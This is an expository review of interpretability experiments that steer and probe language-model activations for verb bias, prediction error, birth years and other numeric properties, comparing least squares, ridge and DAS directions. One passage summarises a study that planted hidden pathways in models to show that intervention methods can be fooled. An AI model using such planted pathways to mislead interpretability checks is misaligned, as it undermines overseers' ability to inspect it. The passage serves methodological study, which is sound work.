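A simple model shows how strict these predictions are. Suppose the Unchanged line has slope k, and raising the regression's reading by one unit of bias raises the PD preference by γ. Flip changes a verb's reading by 1 − 2b, so its line has slope k − 2γ. Setting every verb to a common value b* changes the reading by b* − b, so the slope is k − γ. For k = 0.2, the slopes would be as follows.

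| Condition | No effect (γ = 0) | Half the natural effect (γ = 0.1) | The natural effect (γ = 0.2) | Too strong (γ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flip | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Fully Biased | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Flip reverses the sign of the slope whenever γ is more than half of k. The Fully Biased lines are flat only if γ equals k, that is, only if the edit affects the model exactly as strongly as the natural differences between verbs do. A weaker edit would leave part of the original slope, and a stronger one would reverse it.

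A shift in one direction is weak evidence by comparison. Setting every verb to 1 would raise the PD preference for any positive γ, however small. Adding a vector that promotes PD for reasons unrelated to verb bias to every activation would also raise the whole line, without changing its slope. To flatten the line, an edit has to raise the PD preference for some verbs and lower it for others relative to the rest, each by the right amount.

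As predicted, the Unchanged line sloped upwards, the Flip line sloped downwards, and the two Fully Biased lines were essentially flat, after both PD and DO primes. Zhou and colleagues plot the lines but do not give numerical slopes, so it is hard to say how closely the Flip line mirrors the Unchanged one. In an earlier workshop paper, they found the same pattern when they edited only one component, in the layer where the steering vectors had the largest effect.

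Two alternative explanations for the flat line do not fit these results well. One is that the procedure deletes the part of each vector that held the differences between verbs, but the Flip vectors lose the same part and their line still slopes. The other is that a very large edit drove every preference to its ceiling or floor. This seems unlikely because targets still had a clearly higher PD preference after PD primes than after DO primes.

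Erasing the verb bias could also produce flat lines. The Flip condition gives better evidence that the edit set the verb bias to particular values, because it assigns each verb its own target, and many of these targets are well away from the ends of the scale.

### Twenty-two verbs and the puzzle of layer 5

With only 22 distinct labels, the regression could have memorised the verbs. To check this, Zhou and colleagues fitted it on 21 verbs, predicted the bias of the remaining one, and repeated this for each verb. The Spearman correlation between predicted and true biases was weak in layers 0 to 7, rose to about 0.8 around layer 10, and was stable after layer 23.

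A correlation of 0.8 is good evidence that the middle and later layers contain a scale that extends to new verbs. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 22 verbs, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from just under 0.6 to just over 0.9.

The results in the early layers are more puzzling. Edits already worked at layer 5, where moving the vectors towards PD raised the PD preference, moving them towards DO lowered it, and Flip gave a preference in between. Zhou and colleagues conclude that verb bias is available early as a property of the word itself, but their regression at that layer could hardly predict the bias of a verb it had not seen.

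Layer 5 may represent only which verb is present, with later layers computing the verb's preferences from that. A regression fitted to all 22 verbs would then find a direction that leads away from verbs like "teach" and towards verbs like "ship". Moving a vector along this direction would make it more like the vector for "ship", so the PD preference would rise even though layer 5 had no scale of bias. The edit would work for these 22 verbs, but there would be little reason to expect it to work for a new one.

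The scale may also exist at layer 5 but go undetected because the held-out test is too crude. The test leaves out one verb at a time, so a regression that learned nothing would always guess the average bias of the 21 verbs it was fitted on. That average is lower when the left-out verb has a higher bias, so the guesses would come out in exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −1. A weak positive correlation may therefore reflect more information than it seems to.

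To help decide between these explanations, an experimenter could fit the direction on 21 verbs, use it to edit the vectors of the remaining verb, and check whether the PD preference still moved to the intended value. Zhou and colleagues hold out verbs when they test prediction, but they fit the regression used for the edits to all the verbs. They also describe no edits along random directions, so we don't know how much equally large changes in other directions would alter the slopes. For the middle layers, where the held-out correlation is high, the case for a graded verb-bias direction is fairly strong. For layer 5, the first explanation seems at least as likely as theirs.

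### Editing the prediction error

The upward slope of the Unchanged line is also a problem. With real primes in its prompt, Llama-2-13B shows a downward slope, as the inverse frequency effect requires. With steering vectors, a prime verb that prefers PD pushes the target towards PD, so the vectors reproduce priming but reverse how it depends on the verb.

Experiment 3 asks whether the vectors nevertheless contain the ingredient that the implicit learning theory needs, a measure of how far the prime departed from expectation. Zhou and colleagues define a signed error

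e = b − s

where b is the prime verb's PD bias and s is 1 for a PD prime and 0 for a DO prime. For a verb with a bias of 0.8, a DO prime gives an error of 0.8, which calls for a large adjustment towards DO. A PD prime gives −0.2, a small adjustment towards PD. They tried several other definitions, including the absolute error and the surprisal, and kept this one because a regression predicted it best. They do not present it as a definitive estimate of any error that the model computes.

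The correlation between predicted and true errors for held-out verbs rose through the early layers and peaked at 0.91 in layers 17 to 23. This is higher than the result for verb bias, but much of the correlation may come from the prime's construction. Every DO prime has a positive error and every PD prime has a negative one, and a classifier could distinguish the constructions almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards. If the correlation covers all 44 combinations of verb and construction, a regression that separated the constructions perfectly but ranked the verbs within each at random would still score 0.75 on average. With perfect separation, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 among the verbs within each construction.

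The edits follow the same scheme as before. Flip changes e to −e, the PD edit sets every error to −1, and the DO edit sets every error to 1. This time Zhou and colleagues plot only the change in preference relative to the unedited vector. They predict that this change will rise with the verb's bias under all three edits, most steeply for Flip and least steeply for the DO edit.

DO primes are the simplest case, because the error e equals b. If the PD preference falls by c for each unit of error, Flip raises it by 2cb by moving the error from b to −b. The PD edit moves the error from b to −1 and raises the preference by c(1 + b). The DO edit moves the error from b to 1 and lowers the preference by c(1 − b). Plotted against b, these changes have slopes of 2c, c and c. Zhou and colleagues expect the DO edit's slope to be smaller than the PD edit's, because the PD preference is already low after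 a DO prime and cannot fall much further. For a verb with a bias of 0, the expected change is zero for Flip, positive for the PD edit and negative for the DO edit.

Edits at layer 10 had no noticeable effect, and the lines for all four conditions largely overlapped. From layer 15 onwards, the slopes were in the predicted order. Zhou and colleagues infer that the early layers represent the verb's bias and the prime's construction separately, and that the model combines them into an error signal only in later layers.

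This order of slopes is weaker evidence than the flat lines in the previous experiment. The editing formula makes the largest changes to the vectors whose error is furthest from the target value. Any direction that influenced the choice of construction would therefore produce slopes in roughly this order, even if it had nothing to do with prediction error. The experiment also measures only the change from the unedited vector, so there is no natural slope for the edits to match.

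A simpler explanation could also account for why the edits start to work at layer 15. Most of the variation in e comes from the prime's construction, so an edit to e is largely an edit to the construction. In Experiment 1, the prime's construction had a consistent effect through vectors from layer 15 but not from layer 10. The edits to e could therefore start to work at layer 15 even if no error signal forms between those layers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prime structure partly dominates the variable and that the result is not a full mechanistic account of error-driven learning. Editing the construction alone, with the same change in its own readout, would show how much the error adds.

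### Decodable, editable and ordinarily used

Even if the direction does represent prediction error, the model does not show the inverse frequency effect, a stronger response to more surprising primes, when the experimenter adds the unedited vectors. A regression can decode the signed error from fairly early layers, but editing it changes the model's preferences only from layer 15. The evidence does not support the separate claim that the model uses the signed error in ordinary operation.

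Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, show a similar gap without any editing. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it does not. Models read long sequences of unrelated words that followed a path through a hidden grid, so that only words in neighbouring squares could follow each other. The models' activations came to reflect the layout of the grid. When the models had to continue the path immediately, they reliably chose a valid neighbour. When the path was in the user's message and the models had to answer in a separate reply, they often failed. Their activations reflected the grid just as well in this setting, but the representation was largely inert.

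Llama-2-13B may still be sensitive to prediction error when it reads real primes, even though steering produced no inverse frequency effect. Its downward slopes on ordinary prompts, though noisy, suggest that it is. With real primes in the prompt, attention heads at every later word can use the primes directly, whereas a steering vector supplies only what was present at one verb. Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding a vector resembles transient activation, while error-driven priming may need something closer to a temporary change in the model's feed-forward weights. None of the three experiments tests this hypothesis.

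An edit can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use, because edits can easily create activations that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (r, r), which lies well outside the circle. Such an activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates another part of the network that happens to give the expected answer.

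Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Unusual activations could trigger these pathways, but they stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Liu and Chen then used a method that searches for directions along which interchanges change the answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways involved visibly abnormal activity in individual units, 81–100% of the method's successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways. Measuring how far the edited activation lay from natural ones did not identify which edits had gone wrong.

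The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units leaving their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction the model uses for subject–verb agreement. About 30% of the edits that still worked depended on abnormal activity. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

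The verb-bias edits should be less exposed to this problem than a direction found by such a search, because Zhou and colleagues fit their direction to labels and never optimise it to change the output. Nothing in the fitting therefore favours a hidden route. However, their setup adds one complete activation to another of a similar kind, which can make the result almost twice as long as a normal activation. The Unchanged condition does this too, so the extra length does not explain the differences between conditions. But all four conditions therefore measure how the model responds to an artificial state.

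The evidence that the model uses verb bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the signed error, but it covers only the steering procedure. The flat lines suggest that the unedited vectors affect the choice of construction largely through the direction that Zhou and colleagues found, since equalising the verbs along it removes the differences between them. To show that the model relies on the same direction when it processes a sentence, an experimenter could leave the primes in the prompt, edit the activation at the prime's verb in place, and see whether the downward slope flattens. The same test on the signed error would show whether the inverse frequency effect depends on it.

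Zhou and colleagues limit their negative result to vectors extracted by their procedure, and do not claim that steering in general fails to capture error-driven learning. They extracted vectors only at the verb, before the construction is clear, so they may have missed an error signal at a later word. The workshop paper gives some reason to check later words. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the effects of PD and DO vectors differed greatly at the end of the first object, where the model predicts whether a preposition comes next.

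## Birth years and other numbers: editing what a model says about a person or place

A birth year is easier to check than a verb's bias, because a model can write the year out, while the bias shows only in how the model divides probability between two versions of a sentence. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and it correctly answered 1902. When they moved its activations along a direction for birth years, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. This was an early demonstration that such an edit can change a number in a model's output, and several later studies of numbers in language models build on it.

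### Partial least squares

Heinzerling and Inui took six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: a person's years of birth and death, and a place's population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model questions such as "What is the population of Akhisar?" They saved the activation at the last token of the name, at a layer about 30% of the way through the model, and recorded the number the model gave.

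The label is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Gurnee and Tegmark used true years, so their probes lost accuracy whenever the model did not know a date. Emneby and colleagues also used true years when they re-tested birth years in 2026, which the next section covers. The model's own answers suit an editing experiment because the edit is meant to change the answer. But a high R² then means only that the activation predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong.

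The activation might hold the number the model is about to give, rather than a stored fact about the place, because the words "What is the population of" come before the name. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, compared names inside such questions with names on their own. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the question lowered the average correlation between predicted and true values only from 0.82 to 0.74, so most of the information is present without the question.

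Heinzerling and Inui found their directions with partial least squares regression (PLS), which, unlike PCA, uses the labels. The first PLS component is the direction whose coordinate has the greatest covariance with the label. PLS then subtracts whatever that component accounts for, finds the direction of greatest covariance in the remainder, and repeats. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the coordinates along these components.

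Suppose that activations vary most with a person's profession, less with nationality and least with year of birth, and that the three are unrelated. PCA would find the year only at its third component, while PLS would find it at the first, because neither profession nor nationality covaries with the year. In the experiments, PLS needed 2 to 17 components for its best score, while Gurnee and Tegmark's PCA probes needed 50 to 100. Two or three PLS components were enough for 80% of the best score.

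For birth years, R² peaked at 0.91 with seven components. It was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, where it was 0.43. To rule out chance patterns, Heinzerling and Inui repeated the fit with shuffled labels, and again with random vectors in place of the activations. Neither control produced useful predictions.

They conclude that the model encodes these properties in a few dimensions rather than one. The number of components is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the regression adds up its components with fixed weights. The readout of a seven-component regression therefore depends on a single direction, like that of any other linear probe, and the seven components are the steps PLS took to build that direction.

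### Monotonic representation

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if moving along a direction always raises the property or always lowers it. In their formal definition, the activations of any two people with different birth years differ by a multiple of one vector u. For three people with birth years q₁ < q₂ < q₃ and activations x₁, x₂ and x₃,

x₂ − x₁ = a·u and x₃ − x₁ = b·u, with 0 < a < b

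Heinzerling and Inui test a consequence of this idea by moving one person's activation along u in small steps and checking whether the model's answers come out in order. The idea cannot hold literally for real activations, because it would put them all on one line, so that two people's activations could differ only in year of birth.

A monotonic representation may also space values unevenly. For example, people born in 1900, 1901 and 1990 could have coordinates of 1, 2 and 3. To make the model answer 1950, an experimenter would then have to know the spacing as well as the direction. The same problem arises if the values lie along a curve, as release years do in an experiment described later.

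### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui edited the activation by adding αu, where u is one PLS component, and varied α in 80 steps. They set the limits of α from the range of values along that component in the training data. Later layers can partly undo a change made at only one layer, so they edited five neighbouring layers, at up to four tokens around the end of the name. They chose these settings by a search on birth years in Llama-2-7B and kept them for all the properties and models. They tested the edits on 100 people or places left out of the fitting and calculated the Spearman correlation between α and the model's answers.

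These limits keep the shift within the natural range, but the edited activation can still fall outside it. If a person's coordinate is already high, a large positive shift moves it well above anyone else's in the data. Adding the vector in five successive layers makes this worse because the additions accumulate.

The table gives some of the answers for Popper, with α as a fraction of its maximum.

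| α | First component | Second component | Fifth component |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The first component has the greatest covariance with birth year, but the fifth moved the answers most consistently. Edits along the first component made the model's answers fall to 1619, return to 1888 and then drop to 1815. Along the second, positive edits worked and negative ones had no effect, but the Spearman correlation was 0.87. A high Spearman correlation therefore does not guarantee that an edit works in both directions.

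The results for Zittau, a German town, are stranger. The unedited model gave its population as 40,000. The answer jumped to 10 million at α = 0.1, 1.3 billion at 0.2, and 7.5 billion from 0.5 upwards. Editing in the other direction lowered it only to 12,000. The correlation was 0.98 because the answers were almost perfectly in order. Heinzerling and Inui suspect the jumps reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often certain figures occur in its training text. For example, 1.3 billion was once the population of China, and 7.5 billion was once that of the world.

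A logarithmic scale could explain part of this, since equal steps along it multiply the answer by equal factors. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a scale when models read plain numbers. They compared the average positions of numbers near successive powers of ten along the first principal component. The ratio of each gap to the one before would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale. They estimated a ratio of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for Mistral-7B, but the numbers were barely in order in Llama-3.1-8B. They also warn that PLS can miss this compression.

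But even a logarithmic scale would not explain the result for Zittau, where editing in one direction multiplied the population the model gave by almost 190,000 and editing in the other divided it by about 3. The fitting may have contributed. Heinzerling and Inui do not mention taking logarithms of the populations, and on the raw scale a few very large countries would outweigh hundreds of towns. The first component would then mostly separate the largest countries from everywhere else, and a small step along it could easily change the model's answer from a town's population to a country's.

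### Elevation and longitude

The correlation between α and the answer, averaged over the 100 test cases, varied widely between properties. It was highest, at 0.90, for the year a person's career began, a property that Heinzerling and Inui added for the edits. For four of the original six properties, the results in Llama-2-13B can be compared with the regression results.

| Property | Best R² of the regression | Mean correlation between edit and answer |
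|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation is the hardest of the six properties to decode but among the easiest to edit, partly because the two are scored differently. R², the decoding score, drops sharply if a probe misjudges a few very high places. The Spearman correlation used for editing depends only on order. It also compares the model's answers about a single place, whereas R² compares many places with one another. A direction that made any number larger would raise the answer to "How high is Sondrio?" even if it held no information about Sondrio.

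Longitude also fits this explanation. Moving a place east from Boston to Berlin means first reducing its degrees west and then switching to degrees east, whereas a general push towards larger numbers would start by increasing the degrees west. The explanation is only an inference from four properties, but one could test it by applying the direction for one property while asking about another.

### Side effects

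Heinzerling and Inui ran that check for every combination of properties, including three extra ones. In Llama-2-13B, the mean correlation was 0.85 when the question matched the edited property and 0.58 when it did not. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so edits were only slightly better at moving the property they targeted than at moving others. The reported spread around the 0.85 mean is only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with the separate scores for population and longitude (0.65 and 0.55), so the two sets of figures must come from somewhat different calculations.

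They offer two explanations for the side effects. The model may have a shared direction for "small" and "large", which later layers convert into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. They think this explanation fits the smaller model best, and that the larger one combines a shared direction with more specific ones. Alternatively, the side effects may follow real relationships between the properties. Someone born fifty years later would normally die later too, so editing the birth year arguably should change the year of death. In Llama-2-13B, birth-year edits did change the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68.

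The second explanation cannot account for all the side effects. A town has no year of birth, so a birth-year edit has no real relationship to the answer about a town's population. If such combinations of people and places had shown no side effects, the scores would have varied widely around the mean. The reported standard deviations, 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger one, are too small for that. Many edits to properties of people must therefore have affected answers about places, or the reverse, as a shared direction predicts.

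Negatively correlated properties of places would provide another test. Takagi and colleagues calculated correlations across thousands of places in Wikidata and found that population had a correlation of −0.29 with latitude and −0.09 with elevation. If the side effects follow real relationships, editing a town's population upward should lower the model's answers for latitude and elevation, whereas a shared direction should raise them. Only the sign of the correlation between edit and answer is useful for this test, because its size does not reflect how far the answers move.

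An experimenter could also remove from each direction the part it shares with the others and repeat the edits. If elevation still changed but population did not, the model would have a direction specific to elevation. If neither changed, the shared part would have caused the earlier effects. Heinzerling and Inui propose something similar for future work, adding a constraint against side effects to the regression itself.

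Takagi and colleagues studied the side effects further in four newer models, using only probes. They fitted PLS to one property and applied it to activations from questions about another. The probes reproduced real relationships between properties but often exaggerated them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for the start of a person's career predicted birth years better than the probe fitted to birth years did. When they controlled for the other property, the career probe followed birth years more closely than career starts, while the birth-year probe mostly followed birth years. Area and population showed a similar imbalance in favor of population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the model stores the better-known fact more strongly and mixes the lesser-known one into it.

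They did not find a single subspace that served every property, which is evidence against the simplest version of a shared direction. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found similar evidence for the numbers from 1 to 9. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained further on mathematics, the activations for these numbers occupied largely separate subspaces in different tasks, such as counting and addition. Yet the numbers kept similar relative positions in each task, and a linear map could usually turn one arrangement into another. A model could therefore have a scale from small to large for each kind of question, each with its own direction. The side effects suggest that the scales for facts about people and places overlap more than these number subspaces do, at least in Llama 2.

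### Who was born first?

A model that represents birth years along a direction might also use that direction to decide which of two people is older. Heinzerling and Inui left this question open and later studied it with colleagues in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024). They asked Llama-3-8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", using only people and places whose values the model could state correctly. With the best prompt, the model answered about 75% of questions about births and deaths correctly but only 56% of those about latitudes, where guessing would give 50%.

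The team fitted PLS to the activations at the end of each name, then added a multiple of the first component at the end of the second name. They did this one layer at a time and counted how often the answer switched between yes and no. For births and deaths, the edit switched clearly more answers than a random direction did. The difference was smaller for latitudes, which is unsurprising because the model was close to guessing on them. The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because attention had already carried the information away from the name. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly on births.

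El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves both years and then compares them. Their measure only partly supports this, because it counts every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction. If an edit makes Messi's birth later, the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" should change only from no to yes. Counting the two directions of change separately would distinguish a changed birth year from a general disturbance. The random direction only partly controls for this, since an edit that disturbs the model systematically could also change more answers than a random one. They also did not explore how the results depend on the size of the edit.

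Even when a model can state two numbers, it may not use them to make a comparison. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ten models were asked to state values such as the lengths of rivers and, separately, to say which of two was longer. The models' direct comparisons were right less often than comparisons worked out from their stated values. The models favoured one position in the question and tended to choose the more famous option. For the smallest models, such cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers when these were accurate, but models with seven or eight billion, the size that El-Shangiti and colleagues studied, did not. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all the models more consistent. Editing a birth year could therefore change some comparisons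 but leave many others unchanged, because they depend on other cues.

A model can also fail to use the result of a comparison. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested models on pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Llama-2-7B, a probe identified the larger number 98% of the time from the activation at the end of the question. The model was right 51% of the time and nearly always chose the second number. Yuchi and colleagues did not edit activations, so it is unknown whether changing what the probe reads would change the answer.

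### Comparing quantities with units

Units make it possible to separate two parts of a comparison. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact answer depends on the sum of two logarithms, one for the ratio of the numerals and one for the ratio of the units:

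log₁₀(110/1.2) + log₁₀(0.01/1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The sum is negative, so 1.2 m is larger, but only slightly. The models made most of their mistakes on close cases like this, where one quantity has the larger number and the other has the larger unit.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer to the other when comparing metric lengths. The exact sum explained 69% of the variation overall but only 2% among close cases. Two cruder facts, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82% overall and 76% among close cases. This is good evidence that the model does not simply convert both lengths to a common unit and compare them.

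They made their edits with Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a set of directions so that interchanges along them produce the expected answers. They took the difference between the numerals from one question and the difference between the units from another, and put both into a third question. The model should then answer according to the sum of the two imported differences. The interchanges worked best at the end of the second unit, when the model has just read everything it needs. At every layer they reported for that position, these two differences gave better results than the alternatives they tried, including the two lengths on a common scale.

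These edits support the claim that the model represents the two differences, but they are weaker evidence that it combines them crudely. The expected answer was the sign of the exact sum, so a model that added the differences correctly would also have passed. The method also had far more freedom than a PLS component, with 512 dimensions for each difference, and it trained them on the model's answers. This makes it more vulnerable to hidden pathways like those Liu and Chen planted.

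## Birth years again: why the best predictor can fail as an edit

Heinzerling and Inui's edits changed the birth years that Llama 2 gave, so the model must have some direction that influences them. Emneby and colleagues build on that result by comparing three ways to find such a direction from the same activations and labels: ordinary least squares, ridge regression and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the outcomes of interchanges. Because a usable direction exists, a failed edit suggests a fault in the fitting. Least squares predicted the birth years in the data it was fitted to most closely, but interchanges along its direction barely changed the model's answers.

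### Learning a direction from interventions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea behind DAS with a tiny network that should output "true" only if its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". The inputs (1, 1) become (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true".

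With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the source's first input into the base should produce "true". But swapping the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because each hidden number mixes both inputs. The interchange works if we rotate the hidden pair back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and rotate forward again. The network represents its two inputs along separate directions, but neither direction matches a single hidden number.

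In a large model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher supplies a rule for what the output should be after an interchange. Starting from a random rotation, DAS takes a base and a source, rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the model. It then measures the error between the output and the rule's answer and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for many pairs and never changes the model's weights. For birth years, Emneby and colleagues need only one direction, and their rule is that the model should answer with the source's decade.

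*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that DAS was consistently the best at locating variables inside models. This is unsurprising, since DAS was the only method compared that trained on the desired outcomes. It is therefore a good reference point for how much one direction can achieve, but a good score doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it found directions along which interchanges produced the "right" outputs more often than chance.

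### The weight on each principal component

Least squares can go wrong because of how it divides its weights among the principal components. Suppose that the activations and labels both have a mean of zero. Let zⱼ be person j's coordinate on one component and fⱼ the label. The components are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each one, which is to choose the weight w that minimises

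Σ(w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σzⱼ(w·zⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of people, n, gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of the component with the label. Least squares is the case λ = 0, in which the weight is simply the covariance divided by the variance.

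A component unrelated to birth years will still show a small covariance with them in any finite sample. The covariance's typical size is the component's standard deviation times the label's, divided by √n. Least squares divides this chance covariance by the component's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, so a component that varies less typically gets a larger weight by chance.

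For example, a dataset might have 8,000 people and a label with a standard deviation of 1. A useful component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label, so its covariance with the label is 1. An irrelevant component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and, by chance, a covariance with the label of about 0.00011.

| Penalty λ | Weight on the useful component | Weight on the irrelevant component | Angle between the probe and the useful component |
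|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 77° |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 63° |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.009 | 2° |
| 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.00009 | 0.03° |

With no penalty, the irrelevant component gets more than four times the weight of the useful one. This hardly affects the predictions, because the irrelevant component varies so little that it typically shifts them by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the useful component. But an interchange along the least-squares direction would move the useful component only 5% of the way from the base's value to the source's. With λ = 10,000, the interchange would move it practically all the way. A real model can have thousands of irrelevant components, and their weights add up.

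As λ grows without limit, λ/n becomes much larger than every variance, and each weight approaches n·cov/λ. The weights all shrink towards zero, but their ratios converge, so the probe's direction approaches that of the covariance with the label. Emneby and colleagues note that ridge regression therefore does not simply favour whatever varies most, since a high-variance component unrelated to the label gets no weight.

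That is exactly true only if the component's covariance is zero in the sample. The largest principal component in their Llama data has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. Chance could easily give it a covariance of 1.8, which is more than the useful component has in the example above. At λ = 10,000 its weight would still be tiny, about 0.00007, because its variance is in the denominator. With an unlimited penalty, it would outweigh the useful component. A moderate penalty keeps the weights small for irrelevant components with either the lowest or the highest variance.

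### A toy model in which the right answer is known

Judging an edit exactly requires knowing what the output should become. Emneby and colleagues get this from a small transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained on an artificial process called Mess3 in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). The process has three hidden states and emits A, B or C at each step. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes its two settings, x and α. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, which is 0.05 here, so it stays in its current state with probability 0.90. A state emits its own symbol with probability α, which is 0.85 here, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

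An observer sees only the symbols, so it can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and update it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. If all three states are equally likely and the process emits A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and the next symbol should be A with probability 0.67. Shai and colleagues found that a linear probe could read these beliefs from the model's 64-number activations. The probe also worked on sequences it wasn't fitted on, and it failed when they shuffled the labels. They did not test whether editing activations along the probe's directions changed the model's predictions.

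Every belief implies exact probabilities for the next symbol, so a model edited to be certain of state B should predict B with probability 0.77 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.11. Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes to all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols, weighted by how likely the process is to produce them, so the data contain no sampling error. A belief consists of three numbers that add up to one, so the probe's directions span a plane rather than a line. The researchers edited activations by making the shortest change that moved the probe's reading to the target belief. They started near each corner of the triangle of possible beliefs and aimed at 496 points spread over it.

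Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, found independent evidence that networks of this kind have usable belief directions. They trained transformers on two such processes that influence each other. When they inserted a different belief about one process, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct new one. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, as they should for a graded variable. The researchers could not steer some processes well this way.

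### Three directions compared

For birth years, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts and took the activation in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B at the last token of the name. They chose this layer because interchanges worked best there. They summarise the model's prediction for the next digit as an expected decade, the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 70% to the 1920s and 30% to the 1940s, the expected decade is 2.6.

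Their main measure is the intervention loss, the average squared difference between the output after an edit and the output that the target value calls for:

intervention loss = average of (edited output − correct output)²

For Llama, the correct output is the source's decade; for the toy model, it is the next-symbol probabilities implied by the target belief. Probe loss is the average squared error in predicting the label. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and reported the probe with the lowest intervention loss, which had λ = 0.1 for the toy model and λ = 10,000 for Llama.

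| Model and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

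In both models, least squares has by far the lowest probe loss and the highest intervention loss. Its intervention loss of 13.7 on Llama is the same as with no edit. DAS shows the opposite pattern. Interchanges along its direction move the answers the most, but its probe loss is 0.69. Because the birth-year labels have a variance of 1, this corresponds to an R² of only 0.31, compared with 0.93 for least squares.

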